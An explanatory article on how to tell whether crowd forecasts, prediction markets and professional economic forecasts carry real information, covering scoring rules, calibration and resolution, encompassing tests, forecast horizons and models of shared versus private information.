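# Telling whether an aggregate forecast contains any real information

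## What does it mean for a crowd forecast to contain information?

An aggregate forecast combines many people's or models' forecasts into a single probability or number. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes the mean and median of professional economists' predictions for output and unemployment. Business websites average analysts' estimates of company earnings. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects probabilities from thousands of people and displays their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, people trade contracts on elections and on tomorrow's weather, and outsiders read the price as a probability.

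Crowd forecasts are meant to combine scattered knowledge. An analyst in Russia and an analyst in the United States read different local news, and a good combination of their forecasts should reflect what both know. But people also agree because they started from the same assumption or read the same article, and nobody had anything to add. A published forecast of 70% looks the same in either case, and distinguishing the two requires some terminology.

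### Probabilities, scores and averages

One dry day cannot refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so probability forecasts have to be judged over a long record. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of p per cent happen p per cent of the time. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has told nobody anything about today. That 30% is the base rate, how often events of this kind have happened. Such forecasts lack resolution, which is the use of different probabilities to separate the wet days from the dry ones.

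Two scores are in common use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens therefore scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% always gets 0.25. Statisticians can split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for resolution. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the same forecast it is ln 0.7, about −0.36, and the best possible score is zero. Under both rules, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

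Different rules for combining forecasts can give different results. In an example from Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the median is 25%. A third rule averages the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. Averaging the logarithms of the three odds and converting back to a probability gives about 31%. Log odds are a natural scale because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster's new log odds are the old log odds plus a term for the strength of the new evidence.

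The standard prediction market contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above. The resulting price need not equal the traders' average belief. Manski (2004) argued in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that if traders care only about expected profit and none can move the price alone, an observer learns nothing from the price about the spread of their beliefs, and can place the mean belief only somewhere in an interval centred on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the mean belief. In either case, traders who stake more money have more influence on the price. Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and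 Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume on Kalshi's 2024 election markets.

The common prior is the probability that all forecasters would give before seeing any private information, and it is often the base rate. Public information is everything they all know, including the common prior. Private information is true evidence about the outcome that only one or some of them hold. Noise is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as arithmetic slips, rounding or mood. Dispersion is the variance of the individual forecasts around their mean. It is hard to interpret partly because it can come from either private information or noise.

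### Five forecasters who all say 70%

Five forecasters consider whether some event will happen, and all start at 50%. Each then receives a signal that is "yes" 70% of the time if the event will happen and 30% of the time if it won't. All five get a "yes" and report 70%.

Suppose the signals are independent, so that one forecaster getting a misleading signal doesn't make anyone else more likely to get one. A "yes" signal is 7/3 times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, so each one multiplies the odds by 7/3. Starting from 1 to 1, five "yes" signals give odds of (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Take 10,000 questions of this kind, half of which turn out "yes". All five signals point to "yes" for 840 (16.8%) of the 5,000 events that happen and for 12 (0.24%) of the 5,000 that don't. So when all five people say 70%,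 the event happens in 840 cases out of 852.

Now suppose all five forecasters see the same signal. It points to "yes" for 3,500 of the events that happen and 1,500 of those that don't, so when it points to "yes", the event happens 70% of the time. The right forecast is then 70%, the same as for one forecaster, because the other four add no information.

Five reports of 70% look the same whether the forecasters all saw one signal or each saw a different one. Their mean, median and mean of log odds are all 70% in both cases. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two doctors, one who reads a patient's scan and one who reads the blood test, who each put the chance of good health at 90%. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than that, but any average of the two forecasts is 90%. The usual remedy is extremising, which pushes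 the average further from the common prior. It works only if the forecasters have separate evidence. Anyone who answers 98.6% when there was only one signal can expect a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.21 for answering 70% and the 0.25 for answering 50% without looking into the question. Answering 70% when there were five signals worsens the expected score by the same amount, from 0.014 to 0.096.

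Even when forecasters saw different evidence, the right pooled forecast depends on how that evidence relates to the outcome. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters who have each seen it land heads once put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right pooled answer is also 2/3; if they watched different flips, it is 4/5. Neyman changes the set-up so that the coin has an unknown bias, with any value equally likely, and the question is whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. Each forecaster again starts at 1/2, sees one head and says 2/3, but two different flips now justify only 3/4. Multiplying the forecasters' odds, which gives 4/5, is exact only if their evidence is independent given the outcome.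 That holds for the basket, where the outcome is the identity of the coin. It fails for the biased coin, because the flips they saw both depend on the bias, which tomorrow's result would not fully reveal.

How much information a forecast contains also depends on the prior, which an outsider may not know. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Libgober, 2023) considers a population whose members end up at either 75% or 25%, depending on which of two signals they receive. Those beliefs are consistent with any common prior between 25% and 75%, given suitable signals. If the prior is 50%, someone at 75% has evidence worth 3 to 1, and two such people with separate evidence should together reach 90%. If the prior is 60%, the same person's evidence is worth only 2 to 1, and the pair should reach 86%. If five forecasters all say 70% and the prior is also 70%, they have no evidence.

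A bigger crowd doesn't help by itself either. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), construct cases in which every forecaster says either 1/4 or 3/4, and a very large crowd can split between the two in the same proportions when the event will happen under one arrangement of who knows what and when it won't under another. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), give a more extreme case. A hundred forecasters must estimate the sum of 101 independent random numbers, all from the same bell curve. Each sees one private number and one that everybody sees, and reports the total of the two. Together they know the answer exactly, yet the best possible formula for combining their reports accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the sum. That share shrinks as the crowd grows, because the shared number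 outweighs the average of the private ones.

### Better than what?

People who ask whether a forecast "contains information" often mix up three questions. Is it better than a base rate, which ignores the particulars of the case? Is it better than what is already public, such as the latest poll or the official forecast? And does it reflect more than any one member knows, so that asking the crowd is better than asking one well-informed person in it? Five people can all report 70%, and the answers to these questions can still be very different. In the table, the base rate is 50% except in the top row.

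| What lies behind the five reports | Right answer | Beats the base rate? | Beats what is public? | Holds more than one member's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: such events happen 70% of the time | 70% | No | No | No |
| One published poll that all five read | 70% | Yes | No | No |
| One confidential document that all five saw | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five separate private signals | 98.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

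Each question compares the forecast with a simpler one, called the reference forecast, such as the base rate, the published price or one member's view. "Information" has no meaning until someone names that reference. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the same point about scores, which are hardly evidence of anything without a second forecast to compare them with. The difference between two log scores in base 2 gives the gain in bits, and a gain of one bit means that the forecast put, on average, twice as much probability on what happened as the reference did. A calibrated forecast of 70% gains about 0.12 bits on average over a reference of 50%, and the 98.6% that five separate signals justify gains 0.89 bits. The 70% forecast gains nothing over a poll that already implied 70%.

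Metaculus gives forecasters a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance (50% for a yes-or-no question), and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts. A forecast of 80% on a question that resolved "yes" gets a Baseline score of +68. If everyone else had forecast 90%, its Peer score would be about −12.

Weather forecasts show how much the choice of reference forecast matters. Neyman notes that physics-based weather models do worse than historical averages beyond about ten days, but for tomorrow's temperature the relevant comparison is with other forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices with six public forecasts for seven American cities over 7,590 city-days. An hour after trading opened, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F of the best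 public forecast. Crosier then combined all six public forecasts, weighting them by past performance, as a diligent reader could have done. The market's lead over this combined forecast was only about 3%, and by the morning of the day itself it was significant only at the 10% level. Much of the market's apparent private information was therefore public information that no single agency had combined.

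The 2024 American presidential race is weaker evidence than it looks, because it had only one outcome. Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts of the national result using the Brier score, where lower is better. The four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three well-known poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. A constant 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, so the models did about as well as a coin toss and the markets did better. But a steady price of 59 cents on Donald Trump would also have scored roughly 0.166 once he won, even if the traders who set it were merely lucky. On 24 races for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts drew little money, the FiveThirtyEight model did better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

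A crowd's average forecast can score better than its members do on average without combining any of their knowledge. Suppose five people read the same report, which justifies a forecast of 70%, and through small misjudgements answer 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. Their mean is exactly right, and its expected Brier score of 0.210 is better than the members' average of 0.215. But the mean contains nothing that a careful reader of the report wouldn't know. In practice, simple averaging seems to help mostly by cancelling errors like these. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, analysed geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that simple averages gained accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also combined information held by different forecasters. The gain from simple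 averaging may also be small. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites work finding that a crowd's mean or median is often only modestly more accurate than a randomly chosen member.

Telling which kind of crowd produced a forecast therefore takes evidence from outside the reports. Researchers can score past forecasts against outcomes, check whether members' errors are correlated, or ask the forecasters extra questions, such as what they expect others to say. They can search trading records for informed traders, whose orders predict later prices or outcomes better than chance, and track how the forecast moves over time. They also have to watch for herding, in which people shift their stated forecasts towards what others have said by more than the evidence in those forecasts justifies. If five people herd, they can all report 70% with hardly any evidence behind it.

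## How is the information in past forecasts measured?

The simplest way to find out whether a crowd knows anything is to score its past forecasts against what happened. People most often check calibration, but a crowd that knows nothing about any particular event can pass that check by repeating base rates. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives an example from sports betting. In a sport without draws, half the teams in any set of games win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game, and was wrong in 1% of games, would be slightly miscalibrated but far more valuable. Its Brier score would be 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the market that always gave 50%.

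### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts. Put all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o (1 − o)

N is the number of events, fₖ the probability given to group k, nₖ the number of events in that group, oₖ the share of them that happened, and o the share of all N events that happened. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better and zero is perfect. Resolution is larger when the share of events that happened differs more between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, o.

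In a set of 100 events, 20 happen. A forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated, has zero resolution and has a Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster says 60% for 20 of the events, of which 12 happen, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since 12 out of 20 is 60% and 8 out of 80 is 10%. But the rates in the two groups differ from the overall rate of 20% by 40 points and 10 points, so resolution is (20 × 0.4² + 80 × 0.1²)/100, or 0.04, and the Brier score drops to 0.12. The skill score is the improvement as a share of the reference forecast's score, which is 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 25%. The table adds an overconfident forecaster, who sorts the events in the same way but gives more extreme numbers, and one who always says 50%.

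| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all 100 events | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 60% for 20 events, 10% for 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 80% for the same 20, 5% for the 80 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 50% for all 100 events | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | −56% |

The overconfident forecaster's mistakes are easy to correct. A reader who learns from the record that "80%" means 60% and "5%" means 10% can relabel the forecasts and recover the full 25%. Relabeling doesn't help with a forecaster who always gives the same number. Resolution is therefore much closer than calibration to what people mean by information.

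Even resolution may reflect only base rates. Suppose the 100 events are whether it rains on particular days in two cities, one where it rains on 60% of days and one where it rains on 10%. Anyone who used those two averages as forecasts would get a resolution of 0.04 and a skill of 25% without knowing anything about the weather on a particular day. Hamill and Juras warned meteorologists in *Measuring Forecast Skill* (2006) that pooling places or seasons with different climates makes forecasts look more skilful than they are. Scoring each forecast against the base rate for its own kind of event avoids this problem.

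The uncertainty term explains why a Brier score means little by itself. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that happen 1% of the time scores 0.0099 and has no skill. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about real events, of which 29% resolved "yes". Forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.207, so Gemini 3 Pro's reported score of 0.134 is a skill of about 35%, and GPT-5's 0.149 is about 28%. The 29% baseline is fair to the models because about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", which a forecaster could have known in advance.

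The split also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* gives a crowd's reliability as 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide and 0.0015 with groups five points wide. Narrow groups hold few forecasts, so chance differences between forecasts and outcomes count as miscalibration. In wide groups, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Chance also produces false resolution in small samples. Sorting the 100 events above into ten equal groups at random would give a resolution of about 0.015 on average. Measured reliability would rise by the same amount, so the Brier score would not change.

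### A million forecasts

In October 2026 Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a check of calibration in the journal *PNAS*, using 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet money; Manifold, where they bet play money; and Metaculus. The data cover ten years and twelve domains, including elections, geopolitics and technology, and the forecasts were made from a few hours to several years ahead. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p per cent happened about p per cent of the time, across platforms and in many domains.

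According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), an Israeli news report on the study, the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information did not yet exist. Accuracy improved as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. In Murphy's terms, reliability was good early on and resolution improved over time.

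The preprint *The knowability of the future* concludes from the early calibration that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Early calibration is weak evidence for that, because a crowd that knew only base rates would also be calibrated from the first day. Finding the right base rate for a coup or a product launch takes some knowledge, but it doesn't require knowing which coup will succeed.

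Calibration was also worse in some of the most important domains. NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when researchers pool the domains, so good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration in any one of them. Readers who know the direction of the error in a domain can adjust for it.

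Decker objected that work of this kind leaves open whether markets add to what people would have predicted anyway, and so compared the markets' Brier scores with those of outside forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitics, the markets also beat ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat. Decker concedes that people might have used other forecasts if the markets had not existed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate test, extra money in a market made no short-run difference to its accuracy.

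Other comparisons have been less favorable to prediction markets. In infectious disease forecasting, where traders typically lack expertise, markets did worse than simple baselines (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*). A *New York Times* analysis of the November 2026 American midterm elections, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race. The markets did better than those forecasts close to election day, when the forecasts and polls had become stale.

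### Forecast encompassing

An aggregate forecast can score worse than the reference forecast and still contain something the reference lacks. Economists test for this by putting both into one regression:

outcome = a + b × reference + c × aggregate + error

If c is zero, the aggregate adds no information to the reference, and economists say the reference encompasses the aggregate. If b is zero and c is not, the aggregate encompasses the reference. If both are positive, each has information the other lacks, and the best forecast combines them. For yes-or-no events, a logistic regression on the two forecasts' log odds can test the same thing.

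Romer and Romer used this test in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000). They regressed actual inflation on both the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which the Fed keeps confidential for several years, and commercial forecasts, some of which were averages over many firms. The commercial forecasts were informative about inflation, but they added almost nothing to the Fed's. Romer and Romer concluded that someone who had both should ignore the commercial forecasts and use the Fed's.

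A worse forecast can still deserve some weight when combined with a better one. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with variances of 1 and 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best mixture puts two thirds of the weight on the better forecast and one third on the worse one. Its error variance is 2/3, a third lower than that of the better forecast alone. If the errors have a correlation of about 0.71, the worse forecast's weight falls to zero, because it is then just the better forecast with noise added. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI forecasting system did worse than market prices, but a combination of the two did better than the prices alone.

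*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to company earnings. On Polymarket, traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the average analyst forecast when the contract opens, usually about a week before the announcement. The sample was 299 contracts from September to November 2025. One day before the announcement, the price was on the correct side of 50 cents 77% of the time. Analysts who revised their forecasts after the contract opened moved them in the right direction 62% of the time.

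Seventy-four percent of the companies beat the analysts' average, so always predicting "beat" would have been right more often than the market was a week ahead (68%) and about as often as the market was on the last day. The market was right on about ten more contracts than this rule on the last day, a difference that could easily be luck.

But the hit rate wastes information, because it treats a price of 51 cents like one of 95 cents. Gómez-Cram and colleagues also regressed the outcome, 1 for a beat and 0 for a miss, on the price itself. A calibrated price should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, while a price with no resolution should give a slope of 0. They estimated an intercept of 0.11 and a slope of 0.89. The slope is statistically indistinguishable from 1 and about six standard errors away from 0, so the prices separated the companies that would beat from those that would miss.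 Some of that separation may be the two-cities effect again. It was public knowledge that JPMorgan Chase had beaten the analysts in each of the previous seven quarters when its contract for the last quarter of 2025 opened, and the price soon rose to about 95 cents.

Their test of whether the Polymarket price adds to the analysts' forecast uses the company's share price, which moves on the day of an announcement because the news differs from what investors expected. If the Polymarket price repeated the analysts' forecast, it should add nothing to the explanation of those moves. The gap between actual earnings and the analysts' average explained 3.6% of the variation in the moves, and the gap between the outcome and the Polymarket price explained 4.0%. With both gaps in the regression, the figure rose to 5.8%, and both remained statistically significant.

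This is an encompassing test with share prices substituted for earnings as the outcome. The evidence on earnings themselves is much weaker. Gómez-Cram and colleagues converted each Polymarket price into an earnings forecast, and its typical error, measured as a fraction of the share price, was 0.0129, against 0.0130 for the analysts. The errors are close partly because the method starts from the analysts' average and shifts it according to the price. The shift did remove a bias, since actual earnings exceeded the analysts' forecasts 75% of the time and the market's only 46% of the time. But analysts' tendency to forecast too low is old and well documented, so correcting for it takes no private information.

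Researchers can also check which forecast moves first. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that changes in the Polymarket price predicted analysts' later revisions. On Kalshi's temperature markets, Crosier found that between one update and the next, the best public forecast moved four times as far towards the market price as the price moved towards the forecast. A market may move first because its traders have private information, or only because they react faster to public news. When Tesla publicly reported strong vehicle deliveries on the morning of 2 October 2025, the price of its earnings contract rose from 44 to 80 cents within an hour. Analysts raised their forecasts later, but Tesla missed their target.

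### How far ahead do forecasts carry information?

For a quantity such as growth or inflation, the simplest reference forecast is its long-run average. The error from always forecasting the average has a variance equal to the variance of the quantity itself, which plays the part of Murphy's uncertainty term. A forecast made h quarters ahead is informative if its mean squared error is smaller than that variance:

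information at horizon h = 1 − (mean squared error at h) / (variance of the outcome)

In *Measuring Predictability* (2001), Diebold and Kilian proposed a general version of this measure, which compares the expected loss from a short-range forecast with the loss from a long-range one. In *Content Horizons for Univariate Time-Series Forecasts* (2003), Galbraith defined the content horizon as the distance beyond which a forecast does no better than the average of the series.

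The more persistent a quantity is, the more slowly forecasts of it lose information as they look further ahead. Suppose that each quarter a variable keeps a fixed fraction of its last deviation from the average, plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.4, the best possible forecast accounts for 16% of the variance one quarter ahead, 2.6% two quarters ahead and less than 0.1% a year ahead. If it is 0.9, the best forecast accounts for 81% one quarter ahead, 43% a year ahead and 19% two years ahead. Growth in output is usually closer to the first case. Inflation has often been closer to the second, though its persistence varies by country and period.

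Breitung and Knüppel, in *How Far Can We Forecast?* (2021), built statistical tests around this comparison. The null hypothesis is that forecasts are uninformative from some horizon onwards. One test compares the mean squared error with the variance of the outcome. Another, a form of encompassing test, regresses the outcome on the forecast and checks whether the slope is above zero. The two tests can give different results when forecasters overreact. The mean squared error can then exceed the variance of the outcome even though the forecasts are still positively correlated with it, and the regression can detect that correlation.

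Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to Consensus Economics, a survey of professional forecasters, and concluded that forecasts of key macroeconomic variables, including growth and inflation, are barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead. In *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?* (2007), Isiklar and Lahiri used the same survey for 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004 and found little value in growth forecasts made more than 18 months ahead. The two results are closer than they look, because Isiklar and Lahiri's target was growth over a whole calendar year, and 18 months before the end of that year is only six months before it begins.

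A professional forecast for growth three years from now may be sensible and close to the long-run average, yet contain no more information than the average does. Forecasters may also agree closely that far ahead, since they are all quoting roughly that average.

### How many resolved questions do these tests need?

Each question has only one outcome, so luck averages out slowly. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. The number of independent questions needed is roughly 8 × (s/d)², where d is the average per-question difference between the two forecasters' scores and s is the standard deviation of that difference. That many questions give about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

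If events happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% beats one of 60% by 0.01 on the Brier score on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. The rule gives around 660 questions for detecting that difference. Telling 70% from 67% takes about 7,300. The forecaster who said 60% for 20 events and 10% for 80 beats the base rate by much more, 0.04 per question, so detecting that lead takes about 180.

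Showing that forecasts have some resolution takes far fewer questions than showing that they score better. In that example, random sorting would put 12 or more of the 20 events that happened into the group of 20 questions only about once in 140,000 tries, which leaves little doubt that the forecaster can tell events apart. The lead in Brier score over the same 100 questions is only about two standard errors. Resolution is therefore the better first test for a short record.

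The measured information depends heavily on the reference forecast, because a good reference leaves little room for improvement. Small gains are especially hard to detect in macroeconomics, where each quarter adds only one outcome. About 40 quarters of data are usually enough to detect a forecast that explains 16% of the variance of quarterly growth, but the same test needs about 300 quarters, or 75 years, if the forecast explains only 2.6%. An "uninformative" result can therefore mean that the forecast contains too little information to detect in the available data.

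These figures assume that questions are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose 1,000 questions come in groups of ten about the same event, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Together they provide only as much evidence as about 180 independent questions. Kalshi, for example, lists several contracts on each city's high temperature for a single day, so a million contracts can amount to far fewer than a million independent tests. Bosse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by filtering 14,073 draft questions down to 1,499 and removing duplicates.

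Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also make the comparison less precise. An expert who checked 100 of those questions by hand found that two had the wrong yes-or-no answer recorded. At that error rate, a forecaster who was certain and right every time would score 0.02 instead of zero.

All of Bosse and colleagues' questions were due to resolve within about three months. A forecaster who looks ten years ahead has to wait ten years for the first outcome. Making a new forecast each year adds little evidence, because consecutive ten-year windows overlap by nine years.

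## What do forecasters' disagreements and errors show about what they know?

A crowd's good scores don't show whether each member contributed something. It also helps to measure how far the members' forecasts are from each other and how far their average is from the truth. Averaging largely cancels the members' mistakes when they rely on separate evidence, but not when they rely on the same evidence and so make the same mistakes.

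### One public signal and one private signal

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, turned this idea into formulas. In their model, N analysts forecast a company's earnings. They all know the same public estimate, and each also has a private estimate that nobody else sees. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public estimate has precision h, each private estimate has precision s, and all the errors are independent. An analyst's best forecast weights the two estimates by their precision:

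forecast = (h × public estimate + s × private estimate) / (h + s)

The error in this forecast has two parts. The public estimate's error has variance 1/h and enters with weight h/(h + s), so it contributes h/(h + s)² to the variance of the forecast error. Every analyst shares this error, so its contribution is the common variance, C. The private estimate's error likewise contributes s/(h + s)². Only the private errors make the forecasts differ, so this contribution is also the expected dispersion, D.

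A single analyst's expected squared error, V, is therefore C + D. The mean forecast keeps all of the common error but only 1/N of the private error, so its expected squared error, SE, is C + D/N. An outsider can measure D and SE from past forecasts and outcomes, and then solve for everything else:

- V = (1 − 1/N) D + SE
- ρ = (SE − D/N) / V
- h = (SE − D/N) / V²
- s = D / V²

Barron and colleagues call V uncertainty and ρ (rho) consensus. Consensus is the share of a typical member's squared error that all members have in common, which equals the correlation between two members' errors.

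Suppose one crowd of ten forecasters agrees fairly closely (D = 1), but its mean tends to miss by a lot (SE = 4). A second crowd of ten has D = 4 and SE = 1.

| | Agreeing crowd | Disagreeing crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, D | 1 | 4 |
| Squared error of the mean, SE | 4 | 1 |
| Squared error of a typical member, V | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Consensus, ρ | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Precision of public information, h | 0.162 | 0.028 |
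| Precision of each member's private information, s | 0.042 | 0.189 |
| Squared error if someone pooled all the evidence perfectly | 1.7 | 0.5 |

A typical member is about equally uncertain in both crowds. In the agreeing crowd, the mean is only slightly more accurate than a single member, because everyone shares 80% of each member's squared error. In the disagreeing crowd, the mean's squared error is less than a quarter of a typical member's, so anyone who trusted the crowd that agreed more would choose the less accurate mean.

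The last row shows that the agreeing crowd does hold some private information, but its mean uses little of it. Each member gives the public estimate a large weight, and averaging ten such forecasts leaves that weight unchanged, although ten private estimates together should get much more weight than one. A reader who knew the public estimate could correct for this by extremising, which means moving the mean further from the public estimate. The right multiplier for that distance is 3.5 in the agreeing crowd, which would cut the squared error from 4 to 1.7, but only 1.1 in the disagreeing crowd.

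Analysts seem to go from relying mostly on shared information to relying more on private information as an earnings announcement approaches. Barron and colleagues cite a 1998 working paper by Donal Byard, who used their measures and found that private information made up 20% of the total precision of analysts' information a year before annual earnings announcements, and 56% just before them.

### The effective number of forecasters

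The correlation between members' errors also determines how much a crowd gains from its size. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the two crowds above, the effective number of forecasters equals V/SE, or about 1.2 for the agreeing crowd and 4.6 for the disagreeing one. A hundred forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.98 independent forecasters. A million would count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the correlation is 0.1, a hundred forecasters count as about nine.

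The correlation that matters is between forecasters' errors. Two excellent forecasters will give highly correlated forecasts because both follow the truth, and that correlation is harmless.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, showed that the best crowd has members whose judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. If ten forecasters' errors had a correlation of −0.05, they would count as about 18 forecasters with uncorrelated errors, because one member's overestimate would tend to go with another's underestimate. Adding a less skilled forecaster who thinks differently can therefore improve the crowd. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its expected squared error is smaller than that of a member drawn at random, which is a low bar. When they re-analysed a sports betting experiment with biased participants, they found that the crowd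 was wise by this definition but not particularly accurate.

### When the formulas mislead

Barron and colleagues' formulas require that analysts report their honest best estimates, that their errors follow a bell curve, and that any information two analysts share is known to all of them. The formulas for h and s also require every analyst's private information to be equally good.

Analysts don't always meet these conditions. If everyone in the disagreeing crowd is too optimistic by 1, the mean's squared error rises from 1 to 2, and the estimate of ρ rises from 0.13 to 0.29, although nobody's evidence has changed. If only some analysts are optimistic, dispersion rises instead, and the formulas count the extra dispersion as private information. Herding reduces dispersion, and Barron and colleagues left open how it affects their measures.

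The formulas also need many events, unlike methods that ask forecasters extra questions before the outcome is known. D and SE are long-run averages, and a single event gives a very poor estimate of SE. Nearly half the time, the disagreeing crowd's mean will land so close to the truth that the formula for h gives a negative precision, which is impossible.

The most serious difficulty is that the formulas can count noise as private information. Suppose the ten members of the disagreeing crowd have no private information. They have all read one public report, whose error has a variance of 0.6, and each misreads it in a random way that adds a variance of 4. Dispersion is again 4 and the mean's squared error is again 1 (0.6 + 4/10), so the formulas still attribute most of the precision to private information. But the mean is worse than the report, whose squared error is 0.6.

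If the agreeing crowd's dispersion came from misreadings, extremising the mean by multiplying its distance from the public estimate by 3.5 would raise the squared error from 4 to 5.1.

An outsider who knows the public estimate can use the outcomes to tell whether a member who forecasts above it has private information or has only misread the report. The outcomes should also tend to be above the estimate if the member has private information, but are as likely to be below it as above if the member has only misread the report.

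### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built the BIN model of probability forecasts around this distinction. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss says 25% every time. One who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The second forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, equal to their covariance with the outcome, so all their variation is information.

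Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realising that only one of them counts, and so says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of these forecasts is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625. The difference, 0.125, is noise. Bias is a systematic error in one direction. For example, someone who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time puts the chance of two heads at 36% instead of 25%.

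To apply this to real events, Satopää and colleagues suppose that many signals, some not yet visible, push each event towards happening or not happening, and that it happens if their sum is positive. They scale this hidden sum to have a variance of 1. Each forecaster has an impression of the sum, and three numbers describe the impressions of a group:

- bias: how far the impression is from the true sum on average
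- information: the covariance between the impression and the true sum, from 0 for none to 1 for omniscience
- noise: the rest of the impression's variance, which has no upper limit

The model has to assume that forecasters don't know how biased or noisy they are. Forecasters who knew would move their probabilities towards the base rate to compensate, and would then look the same as forecasters with less information and no noise. The noise the model measures is therefore noise that forecasters failed to allow for, including much of what people usually call overconfidence.

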